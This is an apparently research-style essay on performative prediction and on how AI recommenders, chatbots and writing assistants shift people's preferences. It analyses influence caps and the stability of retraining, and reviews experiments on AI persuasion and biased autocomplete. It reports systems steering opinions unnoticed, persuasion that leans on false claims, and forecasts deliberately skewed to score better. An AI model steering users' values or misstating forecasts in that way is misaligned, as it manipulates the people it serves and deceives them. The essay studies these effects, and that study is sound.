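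Lasting influence uses up the total budget. A constant shift of 0.05 exhausts a budget of 1 after 20 steps, and the assistant then has to return the reader to the baseline and keep her there. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far she is from the baseline at any time. A limit on speed alone would let a system move her any distance from the baseline, given enough time.

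Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to push a centrist reader left or right, depending on chance clicks. Her expected opinion stays in the centre, so the measured influence is zero, even though she is certain to end up on one side. The stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares the full range of courses her opinion could take.

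### What would have happened without the system

All of these methods depend on the baseline, which nobody observes once the system is running. A news reader without the assistant would still get news from somewhere, perhaps from another company's assistant. Suppose the designer uses random recommendations as the baseline, as Carroll and colleagues did, and half the available stories are sensational. The share of sensational stories in the random feed is then 0.5, and the average reader comes to want a share of 0.45.

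| Rule | Share of sensational items if the baseline is an empty feed | Share if the baseline is a random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the preferences she would have had | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Keep her preferences as they would have been | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unambiguously desirable, with inferior policies removed | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.50 only |
| Cap influence at 0.05, then serve the ideal she acquires | 0.10 | 0.40 |

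With the random baseline, the capped assistant can go straight to the stable point of 0.4. The share of 0.1 that it chose before would now break the cap, because it would leave her ideal at 0.25, 0.2 below the baseline. Unambiguous desirability becomes more restrictive. The random feed's share lies between the lowest and highest reachable ideals, so any move away from it is worse as judged by one of them, and the only acceptable choice is to copy the random feed.

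A company could also exploit the baseline. If it measured each release against the previous one, it could raise the reader's ideal from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. Each release would stay within the cap, but together the four would double the amount of scandal she wants. Fixing the baseline at a date before the first release would prevent this, but the forecast of what she would have wanted becomes less reliable as time passes.

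Carroll and colleagues accept that an inaction policy can be hard to define in practice. They reply that a setting where nobody can say what inaction would mean calls for more caution about influence. That is reasonable advice for a designer, but it doesn't provide the number needed for a cap or a forecast.

Even a known baseline may be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If an older product had already hooked a reader on scandal, her natural ideal would be high, and a system that helped her recover would count as influencing her.

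### Influence worth having

Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. A student who thinks mathematics is pointless may come to enjoy it with a good tutor, but the natural shifts reward would evaluate the tutoring using the tastes the student would have had without it. The stricter rule would forbid the change. Carroll grants in his comment that the natural shifts reward might block beneficial changes, and regards this as a tradeoff for protection against terrible ones.

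Unambiguous desirability is meant to reduce that drawback by allowing a change that every reachable version of the student would welcome. But a single version that prefers to be left alone blocks the change, as happens with Diana. Kanwal and Tran say that the criterion would often lead to inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues agree that it might, and suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This puts the burden of proof on the designers. The criterion also leaves a person in a bad situation whenever some reachable version of her would object to the remedy.

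Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as comparing an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. The system is then allowed to change the student about as much as a tutor would, and in a similar direction. This baseline seems more sensible than inaction, but somebody has to choose the tutor, and a tutor who inspires students changes them differently from one who drills them for exams. Choosing a baseline thus replaces choosing between the student's earlier and later preferences. It may be easier, because people can agree that a particular tutor is good without agreeing on what a student should value.

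The size of a change also gives little information about its cause. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research which found that students' preferences about their education can rest on false beliefs about learning, and that correcting the beliefs changes the preferences. A cap would treat that correction like an equally large change produced by a lie. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate rule that a system must not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend.

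### Whether she can direct the change

Under Ammann's test, the legitimacy of a change depends on whether the person could direct and correct it, not on its size. Suppose two readers' ideals both rise by 0.05. One chose to follow more crime reporting, knows her taste is changing, and can reduce the share whenever she likes. The other never learned that the assistant had adjusted her feed. A cap of 0.05 permits both changes, but only the first is clearly legitimate by Ammann's test. If the first reader later developed a passion for criminal law, her ideal might move far beyond the cap, and the change could still be legitimate.

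An AI system can also fail the test by being too cautious. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, also by Ammann, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that refused to show the first reader more crime reporting in order to keep her near her baseline would fail the second requirement.

This is hard to turn into something a designer can check. Carroll and colleagues use a model whose reward functions score what happens to a person and can represent her view of being changed only indirectly. They suggest that letting her rate the move from one set of preferences to another might better capture legitimacy and autonomy, but leave this to future work. A company could more easily check whether readers know about the influence and have a working control to reverse it.

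A working control may not be enough, however, because the change in the reader's preferences can remove her wish to use it. At a share of 0.4, the average reader could turn the feed down at any time, but she now wants exactly what she gets. The company could ask for her consent earlier, for instance each time her ideal has moved by another 0.05. Even then, she might refuse an offer to double her appetite for scandal but agree to each of the four steps, because each time she is asked, the previous steps have already changed what she wants.

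## Whether strong influence leaves a stable point

The drift in the news example stops at a share of 0.4 because the average reader's ideal moves only half as far as the feed does. The convergence theorem for retraining requires a weak response like this. If people react more strongly or abruptly, a company that relies on retraining to keep up with them needs another reason to think the process will settle.

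### A response that jumps

In their 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues gave a short example with no stable point, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, return to it. Applied to the news assistant, it describes a reader who wants only sensational items as long as they make up at most half of her feed, but gets sick of them and wants none once they make up more than half. After seeing a share of θ, her ideal is

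$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta \le \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{if } \theta > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Under squared loss, each retraining sets the share of sensational items in the feed to the share the user now wants. A feed with no sensational items makes her want only sensational items, and a feed with only sensational items makes her want none, so the share alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This happens from any starting share, because the first retraining already moves it to 0 or 1. A performative optimum still exists at a share of 1/2, where the loss is 0.25.

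The convergence theorem does not apply here because the sensitivity has no finite value. Shares of 0.50 and 0.51 produce ideals a full unit apart. Such jumps can occur wherever someone acts on a cut-off. Public schools, for example, often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin schools that found a jump in the likelihood of graduation at that cut-off. A tiny change in the model can therefore change a student's prospects considerably if it moves her prediction across the cut-off.

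### A strong response without jumps

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a stable point, however strongly people react, if their response has no jumps, the permitted models form a bounded range and the loss always has a single best fit. Retraining may still not reach that point.

Suppose readers tire of what they see, so that after a share of θ their average ideal is 1.1 − 1.2θ, or the nearest possible share if that falls outside 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 is stable. But if the company starts at 0.6, retraining moves the share to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327. Each retraining lands on the other side of the stable point and a fifth farther from it, until the feed alternates between 0 and 1 as it did with the jump. The ratio εβ/γ is 1.2 here, just above the limit of 1.

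Fitting each model to older data as well can help. Khorsandi and colleagues, who measure people's reactions differently, prove that ordinary retraining can fail once the corresponding ratio exceeds 1. Averaging the last two datasets raises this limit to about 1.155, and they found no better guarantee by averaging more. In individual cases, retraining with averaged data can still settle above the limit. With readers who tire of what they see, for example, averaging the last two datasets takes the share from 0.6 and 0.38 to 0.512, 0.565, 0.454 and 0.489, and on towards 0.5.

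A company can also force convergence by changing the loss. Suppose it adds a penalty of 0.5θ² for showing sensational items. This raises γ from 2 to 3 and lowers the ratio to 0.8, so retraining converges. But it converges to a share of about 0.41, at which the average reader wants 0.61. The feed is stable because the company now gives less weight to what readers want. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

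### Several learners and chaos

People usually respond to more than one system. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, give the example of hedge funds that all forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In their model, each fund's forecast is a weighted combination of economic indicators, and the weights add up to 1. Each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to that fund's influence parameter λ. The funds' collective influence, L, is the sum of these parameters.

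Each fund improves its weights in small steps, with a learning rate η that sets their size. At each step, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how much that weight contributed to the error, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the indicators are not redundant, there is exactly one stable point, which in this model is also the performative optimum.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given level of influence, the funds converge to this point if their learning rates are low enough, under some technical conditions. They also prove that, with two indicators and a given learning rate, the process becomes chaotic once collective influence exceeds a limit, which they call a carrying capacity. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart.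 The process is then impossible to predict in practice, because a tiny error about the starting point eventually matters.

A single learner with enough influence can cause chaos. In one simulation, the stable weight on the first indicator is 0.7. With a learning rate η of 0.05 and an influence L of 14, a starting weight of 0.2 moves to about 1.00, then 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98. The stable point attracts nearby weights only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48, so at this learning rate L would have to be below about 8.5. If every new fund adds the same influence, any fixed learning rate becomes too high once enough funds have joined.

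In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) try to prevent such failures by adjusting the losses. They define a player's sensitivity as the most that the slope of its loss changes, per unit of movement, when the data shift. Repeated retraining converges if the curvature of the game exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, so four equally sensitive players need twice as much curvature as one. Their algorithm estimates the sensitivities during retraining and adds curvature where necessary. In tests that included a simulated ride-share market, it had lower losses and converged faster than five other methods. But like the penalty on sensational items, the added curvature changes what the players are trying to achieve.

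### Why the stable point can be hard to find

A better algorithm might find stable points that retraining misses, but probably none can do so quickly in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, often because of a fixed-point theorem, but for which nobody knows a generally fast method. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone.

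One of their constructions is simple enough to describe in full. Take any continuous rule T that turns a list of parameters θ into another permitted list, and suppose people respond to a model θ by producing the data

$$g(\theta) = (1-s)\,\theta + s\,T(\theta)$$

where s is a small positive number. Under squared loss, the best fit to these data is g(θ) itself. A model is therefore stable if θ = g(θ), which happens exactly when θ = T(θ). Anyone who could find stable points quickly could also find fixed points of T quickly, and T can be as complicated as one likes.

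This construction needs only slightly stronger influence than the convergence theorem allows. If T stretches distances by at most a factor of K, then g stretches them by at most 1 − s + sK, which is close to 1 when s is small. But a smaller s requires a more precise approximation, because a model that misses stability by some amount misses the fixed point of T by that amount divided by s. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. With a permitted error of 0.001 by their measure, the problem is hard for ratios of up to about 1.07. Fast methods exist when the ratio exceeds 1 by an even smaller margin.

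In the worst case, any method that learns how people respond only by refitting needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The proof of this lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

These are worst-case results, and the news assistant is an easier case because its model is a single number. If readers want more than they get at a share of 0 and less than they get at a share of 1, the company can try 0.5, see whether readers want more or less, and keep halving the interval. This search doesn't work for a recommender with millions of parameters. Its users may still respond more simply than those in the constructions, but the company would have to show this.

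### Randomising over past models

Farina and Perdomo avoid these difficulties by no longer requiring a single model. They let the company use a mixture μ, which means drawing a model at random from a list each time it makes a prediction. A mixture is stable, up to some error, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] \ \le\ \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta')] + \text{error}$$

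The left side is the average loss of the models in the mixture, each on the data it produces. The right side is the loss of the best single alternative model θ′ on those same data. If the mixture contains only one model and the error is zero, the condition is the ordinary definition of a stable point.

They construct the mixture using regret, which is the total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen afterwards:

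$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

A learning algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The main theorem is that if a company runs any such algorithm and then mixes its T deployed models in equal proportions, the mixture is stable up to an error of Regret_T/T, on average over the random data. The loss must be bounded, but people may respond to the models in any way.

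1. In each round the company deploys θ_t and observes z_t, drawn from D(θ_t). The algorithm treats ℓ(z_t; θ), as a function of θ, as the loss function for that round.
2. No-regret algorithms keep regret low even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss function. People's reactions can't be worse for the algorithm than the choices of such an opponent.
3. On the observed data, the average loss of the deployed models therefore exceeds that of any fixed rival by at most Regret_T/T.
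4. The observed data are only a sample. But for any fixed rival, each round's sampling error averages zero given everything that happened before, so these errors cancel on average. The bound then also holds for the expected losses.

A company can get low regret with a small change to retraining, which is to fit each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest data. If the loss is strongly convex and its slopes are bounded, total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. Gradient descent with steps that shrink over time also works, even for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, though for those losses the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

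The theorem extends to any number of learners with any amount of influence. If each learner uses a no-regret algorithm, the list of all their joint choices is stable, so no learner could have done much better with one fixed model on the data it saw. This is compatible with the result about chaos, because Piliouras and Yu's learners keep a fixed learning rate, while the gradient methods that Farina and Perdomo use take smaller and smaller steps. It is also compatible with the hardness result, which concerns single models. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to find, but players with low regret reach a weaker, correlated kind of equilibrium.

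### The jumping reader again

Fitting to all past data changes what happens to the reader whose taste jumps. Each new share is now the average of all the ideals observed so far:

| Round | Share shown | What she then wants | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
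| 8 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.327 |

The share alternates between exactly 1/2 and a higher value that approaches 1/2. After 100 rounds the average loss is 0.275, while the best fixed share would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The mixture of all 100 feeds is therefore stable up to an error of 0.025. After 1,000 rounds the error is about 0.003.

The formula printed in Farina and Perdomo's paper instead puts the shares at or just below 1/2, which doesn't follow from their rule. Such a mixture would not be stable, because a reader who never saw more than half sensational items would always want only sensational items, so a share of 1 would fit her perfectly.

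The mixture is stable only because it keeps changing what she wants. Suppose the company alternates at random between shares of 0.50 and 0.51. The average loss is 0.255, and no fixed share could get below 0.25 on the same data. The two feeds look almost identical, but the first makes her crave sensational items and the second makes her sick of them, so the feed is always about half a unit away from what she wants. Replacing the two feeds with their average, 0.505, would not help, because she would then always want no sensational items and retraining would start to move the feed again.

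In this example the company can't do better by its own measure, because 0.25 is also the loss at the performative optimum. But someone who cares about the reader might object less to the loss than to the constant switching, which the loss doesn't count.

### Rivals judged on data they did not produce

The definition of stability compares the deployed models with rivals only on data that the deployed models produced, so it doesn't account for what people would have wanted if the company had deployed a rival instead.

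Suppose the reader also loses interest in sensational items when they make up at most a tenth of her feed, and then wants a share of only 0.05. Otherwise she reacts as before. A company that starts at 0.5 and fits to all past data will show her shares of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.667 and so on, and will never go below 0.5. On the data it collects, a share of 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a share of 0.5, so 0.05 looks like a bad choice. But if the company showed her a share of 0.05, she would want exactly that and the loss would be zero.

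Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's comparison of stable points to echo chambers therefore also applies to mixtures, since a much better feed can remain untried. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge the general problem, citing worst-case examples from earlier work in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk. They ask what conditions would make stable solutions optimal too.

### Responses that depend on the whole history

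Tastes often depend on everything a person has seen, not just on today's feed. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to this case by letting the data in each round depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Earlier work had assumed particular forms of memory, such as each new distribution being a blend of the last one and the response to the current model. Without such an assumption, the data may never settle, whatever the company does. The extended theorem therefore applies to the sequence of models the company deployed. The sequence is stable if its average loss is close to that of the best fixed model on the data the sequence produced.

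In the version without memory, the company can keep drawing from its list of past models and expect similar data. It can't rely on this in the version with memory, because showing the same feeds in a different order might leave readers with different tastes.

A stable sequence can also involve a large, one-way change in what people want. Suppose readers always want a share that is 0.1 higher than the most they have ever seen, up to a limit of 1. The company starts with an empty feed and fits each new feed to all past data. Readers first want 0.1, and the feed rises to 0.28 by round 10, 0.52 by round 100 and 0.75 by round 1,000. The rise slows because each new observation has less weight in a growing dataset. By round 100 the average loss is 0.01, and the best fixed share would have had a loss of about 0.0095 on the same data. The sequence is stable up to an error of 0.0005, although the readers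 have gone from wanting 0.1 to wanting 0.62 and can't go back.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. But in this example the method slows the drift in readers' tastes and doesn't stop it before the limit. The result does explain why a company would have little reason to abandon its method, since no fixed model would have done much better.

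### The best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point

If stability is such a weak requirement, a company might aim for the performative optimum instead. In forecasting, this can mean giving a forecast that doesn't match the true chance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2020 paper with Perdomo uses the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 76.7 per cent matches the resulting chance of heads, so it is the stable solution. The performative optimum is a forecast of 90 per cent, which makes the true chance 80 per cent. This forecast is ten points too high, but its average squared error is lower, 0.170 compared with 0.179, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

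*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert, human or AI, who reports probabilities and is scored by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports as long as the reports don't affect the outcome. When reports do affect the outcome, an honest report has to be a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probabilities the expert believes will hold once the report is made. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, if the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

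This is because the accuracy penalty for a small misstatement at a fixed point grows with the square of the error, while the resulting change in the outcome is proportional to the error itself. If that change makes the outcome easier to predict, the gain outweighs the penalty when the misstatement is small enough.

In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts differed from the true probabilities by an average straight-line distance of 0.10. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. They prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

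They recommend procedures that hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast, as retraining does. These procedures lead to forecasts at or near fixed points, without favouring the fixed points that earn higher scores. Which fixed point they reach depends on where they start, and this can matter a great deal. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all prove accurate. Under a standard quadratic scoring rule, the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts earn the same score, though the bank and its customers would much prefer the 10 per cent forecast.

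*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that aims for better long-run results than a stable point offers. In the paper's main example, a political party keeps adjusting its ideology to a population whose opinions move in response. Repeated polling and adjusting can give poor results because it ignores how the party's position shapes opinion in the long run. The algorithm adds a second term to each update, which estimates how opinion will respond and actively shapes it. In the terms used for performative risk, this is steering. The party then gains more support, partly by changing voters' views.

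### Which views gain

These results remove one technical objection to treating preferences as another quantity that decisions change. Under strong influence, there may be no stable single model, or there may be one that nobody can find quickly, but a company that learns from all its data can still reach a stable mixture or sequence of models. Someone who treats preferences this way can also reply that stability was only meant to show that retraining keeps up with the changes that decisions cause.

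Because the theorem is so general, stability is weak evidence about how people are doing. The theorem holds for readers whose tastes never change, readers whose tastes the company switches back and forth, and readers whose tastes it moves steadily towards scandal. Knowing that a company's models are stable therefore doesn't help anyone tell which kind of readers it has. This favours the view that when readers' values change, the measure of success changes too, because each round's loss uses the ideal the reader has in that round.

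The planning view also has some support. Regret compares models on the same data, so it ignores how a different model would have changed people's tastes. A learner with low regret can therefore miss a profitable long-run plan, such as the party's, and its low regret doesn't show how much a system that planned ahead could gain from changing people.

A limit on influence can rule out some stable outcomes. For the readers who always want 0.1 more than the most they have seen, a cap of 0.05 measured against an empty feed would stop the share at 0.05. They would then want 0.15, and retraining would keep favoring a share above the cap. The company would have to accept a feed that fits its readers poorly according to its own data.

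## How far AI systems shift opinions and values in experiments

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people respond to the model, and limiting AI systems' influence is worthwhile only if that influence is noticeable. Experiments have measured responses to search rankings, chatbots, writing assistants and social media feeds. Nearly all of these experiments recorded clicks or stated opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

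### Clicks on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the performative power of search engines, which here means their power to redirect clicks by rearranging results. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged some search pages at random. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The result that Google ranked first got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place, 24 per cent when moved to second place, and about 16 per cent when moved to third.

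In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks. A search engine that learned from clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever of these rankings it was already using. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there.

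The changes were small enough that volunteers did not seem to notice them. The analysis assumes that one rearranged page doesn't affect what someone does on the next. This assumption is reasonable for measuring immediate effects, but it leaves out any habits a ranking might create over time. A volunteer who clicks on a different shop because it comes first may still want the same things from a shop.

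### Opinions after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

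The AI systems that tried to persuade people raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Randomly chosen online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, who had researched the topics and could earn bonuses, by 8.3. The size of the AI's influence therefore depends on the baseline, since it is about 13 points compared with a neutral chat but less than 5 compared with a conversation with a skilled debater.

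The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged almost 300 words and appeared nearly instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The difference in effect between the two AI versions equals about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims.

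This pattern suggests that people mostly changed their beliefs about facts. Someone might come to support a lower speed limit after hearing accident figures, without changing how much they value road safety. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because a person's cognitive state includes their beliefs. The new beliefs may also be false. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

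Five to ten months later, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covered a longer period than earlier follow-ups of persuasion by AI, which ended after one or two months.

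The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. If the conversations had made people permanently value the charity's work more, the second donations would probably have been higher too. However, £1 is a small sum, and some people may have felt that they had already given.

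### Opinions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people even when they haven't asked it for an argument. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Participants whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also more likely to say they held the same opinion.

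Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. People's opinions again moved towards those of an assistant that offered biased suggestions as they typed. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, so the shift looks about as large as the 13 points from deliberate persuasion, but the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

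Most people noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task didn't help. A possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with such suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people straight after the writing task, so the half-point shift may fade, as the effect of conversation did. Written text also does not reliably show what people think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how using AI changes readers' impressions of a writer's opinions. A system that learned preferences from such texts could likewise infer a change of opinion in someone who had not changed her mind.

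### Political views after weeks on a feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policies and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ) on a combined index. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither their party allegiance nor their hostility towards the other party detectably changed.

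Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Two people with the same feed setting could therefore see different posts because one had used the algorithm before. The basic version of performative prediction doesn't fit this case because it assumes that the current model alone determines the data. The algorithmic feed is also X's default, so people who started on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it, which may contribute to the asymmetry.

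Persistent effects also make some null results harder to interpret. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. The algorithms may have had no influence, or they may have already influenced users in ways that persisted after the change. In another experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed, which affected users' hostility towards the other party. Replacing a whole feed and reordering particular posts are different treatments, so a null result for one is weak evidence about the other.

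The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X study suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. Suppose that party allegiance moved by 0.005 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the change would be 0.035 standard deviations, which an experiment could easily fail to distinguish from zero among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed. At the same rate, the change would reach 1.3 standard deviations after five years.

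A feed can also move away from what people value without changing their values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly Democrats' values. It proposes that Democrats reply to these posts to argue, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more of these posts. The paper leaves a causal test to future work. If the explanation is right, anyone who inferred values from engagement would wrongly conclude that these users had come to like the posts they were arguing with.

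### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of options, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This requires an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers could get people to fit the assumption better. Participants learned a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared pairs of short routes.

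One assumption is that people prefer the route with the higher partial return, meaning more points so far. Another is that they prefer the route with less regret, meaning fewer points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. Route A goes two moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a total of −1. Route B goes two moves towards the destination, for a total of −2. Route A has the higher partial return, but Route B has less regret, because the best possible final score is 45 after B and 42 after A. Two people with the same goal could therefore give opposite answers if one judges by partial return and the other by regret.

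In one experiment, with 124 people in the final data, participants saw each route's partial return, its regret or neither. Their answers moved towards the rule that matched the number they saw, although nobody told them to use it. In another, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to follow one of the rules, and this also worked. Only the training in partial return carried over when participants then answered questions about a different game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to learn alongside a new game. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some cases.

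When the algorithm assumed the matching rule, showing people the numbers generally helped it learn a reward that led to good play. In performative-risk terms, the designers steered people by changing their answers to lower the model's error, yet the model then served the participants' assigned goal better. But a closer fit did not guarantee a better result. Teaching people to use partial return made their answers fit that rule more closely, while the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

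The researchers assigned the goal and kept a coin worth 1 point throughout, so the experiment could only change how participants expressed that goal. It leaves open whether such methods also change what people value. Outside a game, nobody has a list of the true point values to compare with people's answers. If the news assistant taught its reader to rate stories by immediate enjoyment, her ratings would probably favour scandal more. Those ratings could be identical whether she was answering a different question or had come to care less about being well informed.

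### What the effects imply for sensitivity

None of these experiments measures sensitivity, because nobody has quantified the distance between the systems compared, such as X's two feeds. Each experiment also compares only a few models, while sensitivity is defined over every pair of models.

The average can also stay the same while opinions move, as when half of a feed's users move left and half move equally far right. The difference between two averages is never greater than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, so the average effects in these experiments give only a lower bound on sensitivity. The convergence theorem requires an upper bound, so a small average effect cannot confirm that retraining will converge, though a large enough one could show that the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

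Clicks on search results seem to respond abruptly to changes in the model. Search engines sort results by score, so when two results are nearly tied, a tiny change in the model can swap them and redirect a large share of the clicks. Shifts in opinion, by contrast, seem to grow smoothly with the number of claims in a conversation.

The average response to a feed can be smooth even when each person's taste changes in a jump. Suppose each news reader's taste jumps once the share of sensational items passes her threshold, and readers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the share by 0.01 then changes the taste of only one reader in a hundred. A company that shows everyone the same feed will see a smooth response, but one that personalises its feeds must handle each reader's jump separately.

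There is too little evidence to say whether AI systems shift people's values a little or a lot. In experiments, opinions on single proposals changed considerably within minutes but mostly reverted within months, and party allegiance showed no detectable change over seven weeks. Neither result shows how years of daily use would affect opinions or values.

### Why a short experiment cannot show the long run

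People return to the same AI systems, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The measured effect was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points at follow-up, which this example treats as ten months later for everyone. If someone discussed the same proposal with a persuasive AI system every month and each conversation only restored the original effect, her agreement would never be more than 13 points above where it started. If each conversation added its full effect and the accumulated shift faded at a constant rate, she would keep about 83 per cent of it from one month to the next, and the total would approach 74 points, provided the scale left enough room. Both assumptions fit the two measurements.

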